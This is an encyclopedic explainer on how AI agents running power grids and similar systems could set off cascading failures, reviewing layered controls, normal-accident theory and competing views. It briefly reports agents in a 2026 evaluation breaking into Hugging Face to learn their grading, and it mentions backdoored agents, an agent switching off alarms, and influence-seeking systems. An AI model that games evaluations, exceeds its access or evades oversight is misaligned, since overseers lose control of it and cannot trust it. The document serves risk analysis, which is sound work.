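# Cascading infrastructure damage from AI agents with operational control

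## How infrastructure is controlled and what AI agents could change

Cascading infrastructure damage from AI agents is a possible accident in which an AI system running part of a power grid, computer network, supply chain or industrial plant takes steps that each make sense for its own task but together bring down a much larger system. It could happen without an attacker or a power-seeking AI.

In a hypothetical case, a regional grid operator gives an AI agent the job of cutting running costs. Cheap power comes from plants in the north and most customers live in the south, so the agent turns down the expensive plants near the cities, a few megawatts at a time, and brings in more power over the long lines. Before each step, it checks that every line stays under its rating, that voltages stay within limits, and that the grid would survive the loss of any one line. Every step passes these checks.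 After a month, costs are down and the lines run much closer to their limits. Then, on a hot afternoon, one line fails, and another fails before the operators have adjusted the grid to withstand a second loss. At the old loadings, the grid would probably have kept running. Instead, the diverted power overloads other lines, automatic devices disconnect them, and the region loses power.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a given goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through software tools or controls. It has operational control if it can change the state of a running system (switch a line, move a setpoint, push a configuration) without a person carrying out each action. In this story, each cost-saving step was a locally sensible action, meaning that it served the agent's goal and passed the checks on its own part of the system, regardless of its effects elsewhere. The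 events of the hot afternoon were a cascade, a chain of failures in which each one raises the load or stress that causes the next. How far a cascade runs depends on coupling, which is how strongly and quickly a change in one component affects others.

Under the N-1 rule, a grid must keep working after the loss of any single component, such as a power line. The European Union's 2017 guideline on electricity transmission system operation defines this as the ability of whatever is still in service after a failure to cope with the new situation without breaking the grid's security limits. Operators test this by simulating a list of possible failures. The guideline also defines five grid states: normal, alert, emergency, blackout and restoration. In the normal state, the grid is within its limits and would stay there after any listed failure. In the alert state, it is still within its limits,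 but the operator's remedies would not be enough if a listed failure occurred. In an emergency, the grid has broken at least one limit. In a blackout, part or all of the transmission system has stopped, and during restoration, operators work to bring the system back.

In the made-up case, losing one line moved the grid from the normal state to the alert state, though every customer still had power. Under North American operating policy in the early 2000s, operators had at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state where it could survive another loss.

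### The layers of control in a power grid

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and its frequency shows how closely the two match. All the generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, at 60 cycles per second in North America, and they slow down together when customers draw more power than the plants supply. Several layers of control keep supply and demand balanced, each slower and wider in scope than the one beneath it.

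Protection relays are the fastest controls. They disconnect equipment without an operator when a measured value leaves its safe range. The 2009 lecture slides *Electric Grid Control Algorithms Open Problems* give a timescale of about 100 milliseconds for fault protection.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's grid reliability standards. Its reference document for operators, *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), describes how the grid controls frequency when a large power plant drops out, which happens somewhere on a large grid every day. For about the first 12 seconds, the spinning mass of the remaining generators gives up energy and slows the fall in frequency. Governors, which work like cruise control in a car, sense the falling speed and feed more energy to their machines, mostly between 10 and 60 seconds after the loss. If frequency keeps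 dropping, under-frequency relays cut off blocks of customers within seconds or less. These responses stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to 60 hertz.

Bringing it back is the job of automatic generation control, software in the control centre of each balancing area (a region whose operator is responsible for matching its own supply and demand). The software works from one number, the area control error. Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock drift, it is

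ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S)

where NI_A and NI_S are the actual and scheduled net flows of power across the area's borders, with inflow negative, F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequency, and B is the area's agreed share in supporting frequency, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. In an example from NERC, an area has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310, B is −50, and frequency stands at 60.01. The border term is −10 MW and the frequency term takes away −5, so the error is −5 MW and the area should generate 5 MW more.

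The software recalculates this error at least every six seconds, but power plants take longer to respond, and NERC says this layer of control acts over one to ten minutes. The error doesn't show which lines inside the area carry the power, so a controller can hold it at zero while one of those lines overheats. Grid control therefore already consists of locally sensible actions, even without AI. It stays safe because other layers monitor what each controller leaves out.

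People make the decisions above the automatic layers. Operators take ten minutes to several hours to bring up reserves and restore the ones they have used. Lecture slides from Caltech (2025) describe two market processes that run alongside this work. Economic dispatch sets the output of each plant 5 to 15 minutes ahead, and unit commitment determines which plants will be running 12 to 36 hours ahead. Maintenance schedules and new lines take months or years.

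An agent like the one in the made-up case would work in these slow layers, with no access to the protection layer. But dispatch and planning decide how much current each line carries, and so how close each relay is to its trip point when something fails. The agent can therefore use up the margin that the protection layer was built around, and do it faster than a planning department would. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how advanced AI changes security risk in critical infrastructure, lists "human-paced decision making" among the assumptions operators have traditionally relied on.

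### The same layers in other systems

Cloud networks, logistics chains and chemical plants have a similar structure. The time scales below are rough and vary widely between sites.

| Layer | Power grid | Cloud network | Logistics chain | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Relays disconnect equipment in about a tenth of a second | Health checks drop a failing machine within seconds | Sensors and emergency stops halt a conveyor or crane almost at once | Interlocks close valves or cut heating within seconds |
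| Automatic regulation | Governors and generation control, seconds to minutes | Software spreads traffic and adds machines, seconds to minutes | Warehouse software routes parcels and vehicles, seconds to minutes | Control loops hold temperature, pressure and flow, seconds to minutes |
| Operator decisions | Dispatch, minutes to hours | Engineers shift traffic or push a configuration, minutes to hours | Dispatchers reroute trucks and ships, hours | Operators change setpoints, minutes to hours |
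| Planning | Plant schedules and maintenance, a day to years | Capacity and software releases, days to months | Stock levels and contracts, days to months | Production runs and maintenance, days to months |

Grids and chemical plants run on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Many of their protective devices are separate from the main controller. For instance, a hard interlock, which is often wired or mechanical, blocks a dangerous action whatever the controller commands. In a cloud network, most of the protection is itself software. Engineers direct the network through the control plane, which configures the machines doing the work, and a single bad instruction there can reach a great many machines before anyone checks the result. Logistics chains leave more time to notice a mistake, because warehouse stock absorbs a late delivery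 and a wrong order may take days to do harm.

Grid operators can quantify how strongly their area is coupled to equipment outside it. Under the European Union guideline, each piece of outside equipment has an influence factor, which is the largest change in power flow or voltage that its loss would cause on any component inside the operator's area. If the factor is above a set threshold, the operator has to treat the loss of that equipment as a threat to its own area. The N-1 check therefore covers failures outside the operator's area as well, at least when equipment breaks.

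Software can link infrastructure systems that have no physical connection. Thapa and colleagues define cross-system cascade risk as the possibility that a local failure or bad decision involving AI spreads to other infrastructure through technical, informational, organisational or supply-chain dependencies. They point out that shared models and synchronised automation can create paths that a map of physical connections would miss. If ten grid operators ran the same agent and it overlooked the same risk at each of them, all ten might reduce their margins in the same week, and no influence factor would capture that link.

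### Advice, approval and autonomous action

What an agent could do to such a system depends on the authority its operator gives it. An agent that only gives advice has no operational control, because people decide which recommendations to accept and carry them out themselves. An agent that acts after approval prepares an action and executes it once a person agrees. An autonomous agent acts without approval, and people at most watch and step in.

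Other schemes divide autonomy more finely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision rather than a by-product of capability, since a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only call a calculator may be harmless even if it runs unsupervised all day. Infrastructure becomes exposed when an agent can take a wide range of actions with little supervision.

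Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four modes of oversight for machines that control infrastructure: the machine acts with no routine human involvement, a supervisor can override it, a person must approve each important action, or people set the goals and limits within which it works. They consider the difference between override and approval crucial. An override comes after the action has begun, and a relay on a grid can trip within a tenth of a second. They would choose the level of human control according to the time available as well as the stakes. They would leave millisecond load balancing to machines, because people are too slow for it, and require human approval for restoring service after an outage, where an error could do major harm and there is time to think.

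Approving an action also does not make it reversible. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), whether a step can be undone depends on the step itself and how hard it is to roll back in practice, not on who authorised it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for deciding how much autonomy to permit, contrasts a coding agent's reversible changes to a source-control repository with an agent's irreversible commands in an industrial chemical process. Grid switching is only partly reversible. An operator can close an opened line again within moments, but this does not restore other lines that tripped in the meantime.

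An AI agent that is only authorized to advise still makes the decisions in practice if people nearly always accept what it proposes. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI assistant helps a transmission operator diagnose incidents. The assistant draws on a document that an attacker has corrupted and recommends an unsafe switching action. The human operator, tired and short of time, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. An out-of-date manual could produce the same recommendation without any attacker.

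### Reckless agents, attackers, power-seekers and bugs

A reckless agent gives too little weight to the harm it may cause in pursuing its task, but it does not seek power or resist control. The cost-cutting agent brings down the grid whether or not it is reckless. It is reckless if it has data showing how thin the margins have become and continues anyway. If nobody has given it any information about the risk beyond its N-1 check, whoever set the task is at fault.

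An attacker wants the damage, or at least accepts it in pursuit of another goal, and will look for the weakest point. A reckless agent does not seek damage and would cause it wherever its task happened to lead. A power-seeking AI tries to gain resources or escape control because these would help with almost any goal. An ordinary software bug makes a program fail to do what its designers intended, whereas the cost-cutting agent did exactly what its instructions called for. Engineers can also usually reproduce a bug and correct the code.

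These categories overlap in practice. Sharma and Pursiainen separate weaknesses that arise inside a system from those that come from outside, and add a mixed class in which outside pressure exploits or speeds up an internal weakness. The corrupted document belongs to this mixed class. The boundary with power-seeking is also unclear. An agent that switches off an alarm because it keeps interrupting its work has weakened human control, and a log of its actions might look the same as that of an agent that did so to escape control. An objective that leaves out the value of spare capacity is arguably a bug in the specification. Distinguishing such failures from ordinary bugs is still useful, because testing that each component does what it should will catch many ordinary bugs but would have passed every step the cost-cutting agent took.

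### Outage, collapse and catastrophe

An outage is a loss of service in one part of a system while the rest keeps working and can help with the repair. The European Union guideline similarly distinguishes local grid disturbances, which have no risk of spreading beyond one operator's area, from wide-area disturbances, which could spread. In a system-wide collapse, the interconnected system itself stops. Operators may then need a black start, which means restarting the grid from generators that need no outside power. A catastrophe is harm that continues after the restart, either deaths on a large scale or equipment so badly damaged that repair takes many months.

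The blackout of August 14, 2003 in the northeastern United States and Ontario was a collapse. It cut off an estimated 50 million people, and some places in the United States waited four days for power, but the region did not have to rebuild its grid. Such events can end this way partly because relays disconnect equipment before it burns out, which widens the blackout but leaves equipment that can be switched back on. A collapse could still become a catastrophe if it lasted long enough for hospitals and water pumps to run out of backup power, or if the protective devices also failed.

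There are three competing views of the danger. The first is that agents doing ordinary tasks could bring down tightly coupled systems, because no single check covers the combined effect of many sensible steps. The second is that the layers of protection that already contain human error and equipment failure would also contain an agent's mistakes. People who hold the third view expect most of the trouble to come from rushed changes and ageing systems, with AI as one more source of hasty change. The three camps disagree about how tightly coupled real systems are, how much operational control agents hold, and whether human operators could step in before a cascade was over. They also disagree about whether technical limits would hold against a capable controller and how much of the damage would last. Regulatory requirements affect all of these questions.

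## The view that agents doing ordinary tasks could bring down coupled systems

On this view, the cost-cutting agent in the hypothetical case is dangerous because it did its job well. People who hold the view expect companies to give agents many jobs like that one, and their argument has five premises:

1. Infrastructure companies will give agents operational control, because agents are faster and cheaper than people.
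2. Each agent's goal, and the information it acts on, will cover only part of the system.
3. The parts are tightly coupled, so an action in one part changes conditions in others.
4. Once damage starts to spread, it spreads faster than people can react.
5. Agents built on the same underlying model may make the same mistake at the same time.

The argument doesn't strictly need the last premise, because one agent could start a cascade even if no other agent shared its mistake. Shared mistakes could make the damage worse, since a system that can absorb one error may not absorb ten at once. The conclusion is that agents could bring down a system this way, and many who hold this view would add that with enough agents it will happen eventually. None of the premises includes a rate, so the argument is compatible with a collapse every five years or every five hundred.

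### Partial goals and fast reactions

The reasons to expect companies to hand control to AI agents are mostly economic. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey with 44 authors, argues that agents which act on their own and adapt as they go will have a competitive advantage over systems that wait for a person. A company that insists on human approval would then fall behind competitors that don't.

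People who hold this view also argue that an AI system can work as intended when engineers test it alone and still contribute to serious harm once it joins a network. In *Looking Forward*, the reliability engineers Xing and Lin (2025) say this can happen because no single agent has a view of the whole system, and some harmful patterns appear only when many agents are running at once.

Putting all the agents under one owner would not necessarily help. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, looked only at agents that a single organisation controls, and still concluded that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In one failure mode they describe, each agent pursues a reasonable objective, but together the agents produce a poor result.

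This reasoning is about agents in general and is not based on measurements from a grid or a plant. Hammond and colleagues ran one small experiment on how errors build up along a chain. They had GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well the model could answer factual questions from the new text. Correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. The model was weak by current standards and the prompts asked for changes of style, so the results are weak evidence about a modern control room. But the experiment shows a loss that would be easy to miss when checking any single step.

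The standard example of how quickly such damage can happen is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, with trading volume almost eight times that of the same period the day before. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs made the crash worse by exploiting brief imbalances in the market, though they did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues point out that competition had pushed firms to use programs much faster than the people supervising them, and expect more such instability wherever fast agents interact. The comparison with infrastructure is imperfect. A power grid has physical protection that a stock market lacks, but a region usually takes longer to recover from a blackout than the market took to recover from the crash, when share prices regained most of the loss the same afternoon.

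### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the premise about coupling after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, he argued that some systems are bound to have accidents because of how their parts interact, however many warnings and safeguards engineers add.

Two properties make a system prone to this. A system is interactively complex if its components can affect one another outside the usual sequence of production, including in ways that nobody planned. It is tightly coupled if there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", as the book puts it in a passage quoted in the essay *When Accidents Are Normal*. Operators don't understand what is happening because of the complexity, and the tight coupling leaves them no time to find out. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow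 from the system's design, however often they happen.

*Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, by the blogger Jason Collins, retells one of Perrow's cases, an airliner fire traced to a coffee maker. The crew put the fire out, but it reignited twice during the descent and landing. Unable to dump fuel, they landed at night, 21,000 pounds overweight, without working landing flaps, thrust reversers or antiskid system. The brakes caught fire and failed, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. A coffee maker is a simple device, and an engineer who approved this one would have had little reason to consider how it might affect the flaps.

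AI agents could make infrastructure both more tightly coupled and more complex. Spare capacity costs money, so an agent told to cut costs will tend to remove it, and losing that slack tightens the coupling. Agents would also add complexity, since a shared model or forecast can link utilities that have no power line between them. The added complexity may matter most for power grids, which Perrow classed as tightly coupled but fairly linear, meaning that their parts mostly interact in expected sequences. A grid full of adaptive agents would be less linear than the grids he described.

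Accidents would also be harder to understand afterwards. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) recount how a yellow maintenance tag at Three Mile Island covered the indicator lights for a valve, and the operators did not notice that the valve was closed. Investigators could find the tag, but the inner workings of deep learning systems, they argue, can be hard to explain even in hindsight. They conclude that organisations should try to keep accidents from cascading as well as prevent them.

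An obvious safeguard is to have a second agent supervise the first. Perrow thought that adding safeguards can backfire, because each one is another component that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Perrow's theory is hard to test. If a plant runs for fifty years without a disaster, a supporter can still say that the accident hasn't happened yet. Hendrycks and colleagues point to organisations that have run nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control for long periods without catastrophe. These organisations study every near miss, encourage staff to report mistakes and rehearse for surprises. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend these habits to AI developers but do not think they would be enough. Perrow also accepted that changing a system's structure can make it safer. He thought this had happened in air traffic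 control, where better organisation and technology had reduced complexity and loosened the coupling. Tight coupling is therefore partly a design choice, and its extent has to be assessed separately for each system.

### A smart grid full of trading agents

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, gives the most detailed version of this view for a power grid. Its scenario is a grid with agents at every level. In each home, an energy management system buys and sells power on behalf of solar panels, a battery and appliances. Virtual power plants, which are companies that pool the output of many homes, bid in the wholesale market. At the grid operator, agents forecast demand, relieve overloaded lines and allocate reserves, and other agents trade across borders. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that grid control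 currently relies mainly on human operators, so the agents at the grid operator are an assumption. They then describe four ways the agents could go wrong together.

**Herding.** In this scenario, a favourable forecast for renewable energy crosses the threshold at which several trading programs buy. The price rises a little, so programs that follow price trends buy too. The trade press reports the rise, and programs that trade on news also buy. The price moves away from the real cost of generating power until an outage or a wave of selling brings it down. Darius and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues, who found that participants in energy markets followed one another more closely during oil price swings and crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic. That is evidence of herding in existing markets, not among AI agents. Darius and colleagues concede that mature trading agents would not follow a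 trend forever, and claim only that a short burst of imitation could be enough.

**Tacit collusion** can arise between bidding programs without any agreement between people. One company's program raises its price slightly, and a competitor's program responds by raising its own without losing customers. Because the first increase was profitable, the first program keeps it or goes higher, and prices end up near monopoly levels. Paudel and Das provide direct experimental support for this pattern. They simulated competing operators of electric-car charging stations whose pricing programs learned by trial and error, and measured between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion, which Darius and colleagues interpret as moderate. Collusion mainly makes customers pay more. Darius and colleagues add that it leaves the market fragile and could feed into herding, but they support that step only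 with a diagram of feedback loops, without an experiment.

**Chaotic markets.** Some agents follow trends, some bet against them, and some manipulate the others, for example by making small purchases that look like the start of a trend and then selling to the agents that follow. Darius and colleagues expect bubbles of unpredictable size to form and burst continually, by analogy with physical and biological systems in which a fast amplifying process competes with a slower damping one. Their prediction is conjecture, although each type of agent is realistic enough on its own.

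Agents that learn a shared task by trial and error can develop their own code for exchanging information, which people generally can't read. Researchers have seen this repeatedly in simple games. In work closer to a grid, Zhang and colleagues trained agents to communicate only when it was useful, which cut their messages by up to 30 to 40 percent while keeping voltage at least as stable as before. This benefit is fairly well supported, more so than the danger. In the feared scenario, operators can't tell normal traffic from a fault because they can't read the messages. A disturbance then breaks the agents' coordination, protective functions stop working, and failures spread across the grid.

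For the later steps of that chain, Darius and colleagues cite experiments from other settings. Chen and colleagues planted hidden triggers in cooperating agents that made them choose the worst available action. In an experiment by Piatti and colleagues, AI agents that shared a resource failed to cooperate and used it up. Neither study involved a power grid, and the first required an attacker. The scenario also attributes the collapse mainly to an attacker who feeds the agents false signals, with an internal fault as the alternative cause, so it is weak support for the view that agents could cause a collapse without an attacker.

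The largest gap in the argument is the step from a price bubble to a blackout, which Darius and colleagues do not test. A bubble does not overload a transmission line by itself, but a sudden change in demand could connect the two. Suppose a million homes each have a car charger that draws 7 kilowatts, and a sudden fall in price leads their agents to switch the chargers on in the same minute. Demand would jump by 7,000 megawatts, several times the output of a large power plant, and grid frequency would drop as it does when plants fail. This could happen without an attacker or a secret code, and with each agent making a sensible choice for its own household. Whether a grid could withstand the jump depends on its size and reserves.

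### When agents fail together

Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable ones. These models also share much of their training data, so companies that use competing models could still be exposed to the same blind spot. They note that some newer developers have produced competitive models at lower cost, which would make the market more varied.

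Suppose, for illustration, that ten grid operators each use an agent with a 1 percent chance of making a serious misjudgement in a heat wave. If the agents err independently, the chance that at least one errs is about 10 percent, but the chance that two or more do is only about 0.4 percent. If all ten run the same model and always err together, the chance of any error drops to 1 percent, but all ten agents then err at once. The average number of errors is the same in both cases. A grid that follows the N-1 rule is built to survive one failure, so it copes far better when the errors are independent. Real agents would fall between the two cases, since operators give them different data and instructions.

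The same problem affects the safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that layering protections against harmful AI behaviour works only to the extent that the layers don't fail under the same conditions. A monitoring agent that runs on the same model as the agent it monitors may well miss what that agent missed. Reid and colleagues describe a related problem, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, which makes their agreement look more reassuring than it should.

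Agents could also fail together without sharing a model. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could cause a few automated systems to misbehave. Their misbehaviour would push other systems further from the situations they were trained on, so those would start to fail as well, and people would panic and make it worse. Christiano called the end point a correlated automation failure and thought that society could eventually become too dependent on automation to recover from one. He also thought people might not get much warning, because if engineers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to alarm anybody.

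Christiano's account supports the ordinary-tasks view only in part. The systems he was most worried about seek influence, and they stop cooperating once a catastrophe would leave them better off. He distinguished his scenario from normal accidents because people would still face these capable systems afterwards and probably could not get rid of them. He also wrote in the discussion below the post that his median expectation was for people to solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. But failures can spread from one system to the next even if no agent seeks influence. For example, a forecasting agent that has never encountered a grid during a spreading failure will forecast badly whatever its goals are.

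### Keeping unproven AI away from infrastructure

Hendrycks and colleagues advise, in a summary of their paper for the Center for AI Safety, that AI should not oversee critical infrastructure "unless proven safe". They also recommend designing systems to be loosely coupled, so that a failure in one component doesn't bring down others, and to fail in the least harmful way. The advice about infrastructure appears in their discussion of AI that escapes human control, but it would also cover an agent doing an ordinary task.

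The advice puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the agent. If the premises above are right, that burden would be hard to meet, because the company would need to show that its agent is safe alongside other companies' agents, some of which may not exist yet. Taken literally, the advice comes close to a ban. Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University has similar worries but is more permissive in his HSToday column, *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*. He fears that a grid AI in an unprecedented heat wave could calculate that cutting off a region is the best option and set off a cascade. He would still keep AI in infrastructure, because he thinks the gains in efficiency are too large to give up, but would require manual overrides, independent monitoring and tests under rare conditions.

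### The weakest premise

These works offer the least support for the premise that companies will give agents operational control of critical equipment. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare and often confined to tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Their examples of agents already at work came from trading and military advice, and they listed energy and transport as likely next steps. The Fraunhofer scenario takes grid-level agents as given. The argument from competition is also weaker for grid operators than for trading firms, because many grid operators are regulated monopolies and won't lose customers to a rival if they keep people in the control room.

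Agents may be able to affect a power grid even if its operator gives them no control. Households, traders and virtual power plants, which do face competition, decide for themselves whether to use agents, and their decisions change how much power flows through the grid. Inside the control room, even an agent that only gives advice can end up making the decisions.

This answer is convincing about who will use agents, but it makes the rest of the argument harder to support. An agent in a household can switch a car charger on or off but cannot open a transmission line, and a trader's order passes through the grid operator's own checks before any plant changes its output. Agents like these could bring down a grid only if their combined effect were too large and sudden for dispatch, reserves and relays to contain. The view therefore depends mostly on how tightly markets and household devices are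 coupled to the physical grid, which Darius and colleagues did not test.

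## The view that layered protection would contain an agent's mistakes

People who expect an AI agent's mistakes to stay local point out that infrastructure already relies on machines that break and staff who make mistakes. Suppose an agent misreads a forecast and orders a 1,000-megawatt power plant to shut down on an evening of high demand. Governors and reserves would make up the loss, as they do when a boiler pipe bursts. Operators plan for losing the plant whatever the cause, and such losses almost never lead to a blackout.

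Most of the devices that limit the damage are also outside the agent's control. An agent that can only change power plants' output cannot stop a relay from disconnecting an overloaded line, and one that chooses setpoints in a chemical plant cannot override a hard interlock.

This reasoning works best for mistakes that resemble equipment failures. An N-1 study covers the loss of one component at a time, but an agent could send the same wrong command to forty plants at once. Engineers can address this by limiting what each agent controls. If an agent cannot switch more power than the largest plant supplies, its worst single command causes a loss no bigger than one the operators already plan for. That limit no longer helps if ten agents make the same mistake together. This approach also carries over poorly to cloud networks, where most of the protection is itself software.

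### Whether operators will be slow to hand over control

The containment view also assumes that operators will be slow to hand over control. The US Department of Energy's work on AI gives some idea of how quickly that could change. In April 2024, the department released a summary report on the potential benefits and risks of AI for critical energy infrastructure. In the announcement, *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*, it also promised to discuss both further with the energy sector.

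By 2026, the department's Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy, was funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). One grant went to a team led by Arizona State University for a scenario-planning tool (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, also by Larson, described a partnership that uses AI to automate nuclear reactor control.

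None of this shows that energy companies have handed over control. A person still has to act on what a planning tool produces, and the partnership on reactor control is research that doesn't put an agent in charge of a commercial plant. But the department is now helping to develop automatic control as well as tools that advise operators.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the use of AI in US infrastructure is already growing faster than the safeguards. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, which would give people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. However, their warning covers every kind of AI, including forecasting models that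 a utility may depend on heavily but that cannot open a switch.

### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed argument that AI adoption will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise before they gained much from it. They expect adoption to be slowest where errors have the most serious consequences.

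Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes a review of about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether someone will commit a crime. Most used simple, decades-old techniques. They attribute this largely to safety, because complex models are hard to test under every condition in which they will be used. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

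None of these examples comes from a control room. The sepsis tool arguably counts against the argument, since hospitals were using it before anyone found the flaw. Regulated infrastructure may well be more cautious, but the claim needs evidence from utilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control through ordinary engineering. They list audits, monitoring, backup components, and circuit breakers that halt operations when a measurement crosses a safety threshold. These measures fall between relying on training an AI model to behave well, which they don't think is enough, and having a person approve every action. They oppose the latter because the approver tends to start approving actions without checking them, or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. They also recommend least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each user or program only the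 access its task requires. Where people are too slow, as in parts of nuclear reactor control, engineers can build narrow automatic tools and leave the overall system to human operators.

These methods could have helped in the hypothetical case of the cost-cutting agent. The grid operator might have forbidden the agent to reduce spare generation near the cities below a fixed amount, or allowed it to change the pattern of power flows only slightly each week. Either limit would have slowed or stopped the loss of margin. But someone has to know which margin matters before writing the limit, and in that case the only checks were line ratings, voltages and the N-1 rule.

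Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous agents to reveal themselves earlier, in less important jobs. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get a more responsible job. This is plausible for an agent that lacks common sense. But the cost-cutting agent would probably have done very well in a trial on a small grid with plenty of spare capacity, where it would have saved money and its effect on the margins would have done no harm.

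Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless companies to do worse in the market in many industries, as happened with self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did better than Cruise and Uber. Grid operators face weaker market pressure because customers bear much of the cost of a blackout and usually can't switch to another grid. Narayanan and Kapoor would use regulation where companies can pass the costs of poor safety on to others.

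Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of their position in September 2026. OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation had gained access to the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They argued that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem.

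They still think failures will give warning. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework remains correct unless past trends break, for instance if AI begins to improve itself. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, although they still expected human and organisational change to set the pace.

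The revision matters for infrastructure because layered protection works only if somebody installs and maintains it. Utilities have far more practice at this than AI companies do. But a utility that is careful with its own agents could still be exposed to someone else's, as Hugging Face was when agents it had not deployed broke into it.

### What a cascade argument has to show

Much of the case for containment is about the burden of proof. In "From Local Failure to Global Catastrophe", a section of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask how a local disruption could become a disaster on the scale of a civilisation. They accept that electricity, communications, transport and finance depend on one another, but argue that interconnection alone does not show that a failure will spread. A backup supplier, an independent operator or emergency procedures may contain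 it.

Sienicki and Sienicki discuss a 2010 model by Buldyrev and colleagues in which two networks depend on each other and failures pass back and forth between them. The combined system can be much more fragile than either network alone. Sienicki and Sienicki say that researchers need evidence about actual dependencies and protective measures to apply this to real infrastructure. They say anyone who predicts a cascade should identify what carries the failure from one part to the next and explain why each relevant barrier would be insufficient. This includes earlier barriers, such as testing before deployment and access restrictions, and later ones, such as human intervention and recovery.

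This is a useful test for the earlier example of a million household agents that switch on car chargers in the same minute and add 7,000 megawatts of demand. Predicting a collapse requires evidence that the chargers would respond together and that the reserves couldn't cover the jump. The second condition is plausible in continental Europe, where the European Union guideline sizes the fastest reserve for a sudden imbalance of 3,000 megawatts. It also requires evidence that the under-frequency relays would disconnect too few customers to stop the frequency from falling. Without evidence about the relays, the example supports a prediction of a serious outage but not of a system-wide collapse.

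Part of Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis weakens the containment view, which they do not defend. Like Dung and Mai, they warn that barriers can fail together, and conclude that the number of barriers matters less than what the barriers depend on. If five barriers each fail independently one time in ten, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. If a corrupted data feed also disables all five once in 1,000 cases, the chance of total failure rises to about one in 1,000, and a sixth barrier using the same feed would barely reduce it.

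A cascade can also disrupt the response to it. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a communications failure that hinders emergency coordination, which delays repairs and so prolongs the communications failure. A barrier that works in a drill may therefore be unavailable in a real emergency.

### The cost of refusing automation

Keeping AI out of infrastructure also has risks. The epidemiologists Anderson and Bell attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to the 2003 blackout. If automation prevents outages, delaying it leads to more deaths as well as financial losses. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar complaint about resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

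Grids are also becoming harder to run by hand, because wind and solar output changes with the weather. *AI for the Grid*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how AI tools can improve forecasts and turn large amounts of live data into decisions that keep the grid stable and restore service quickly after an outage. AI may even help with the lack of a complete map of the connections between coupled systems, which is what worries people most about them. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US energy officials say AI is helping them model how critical systems depend on one another.

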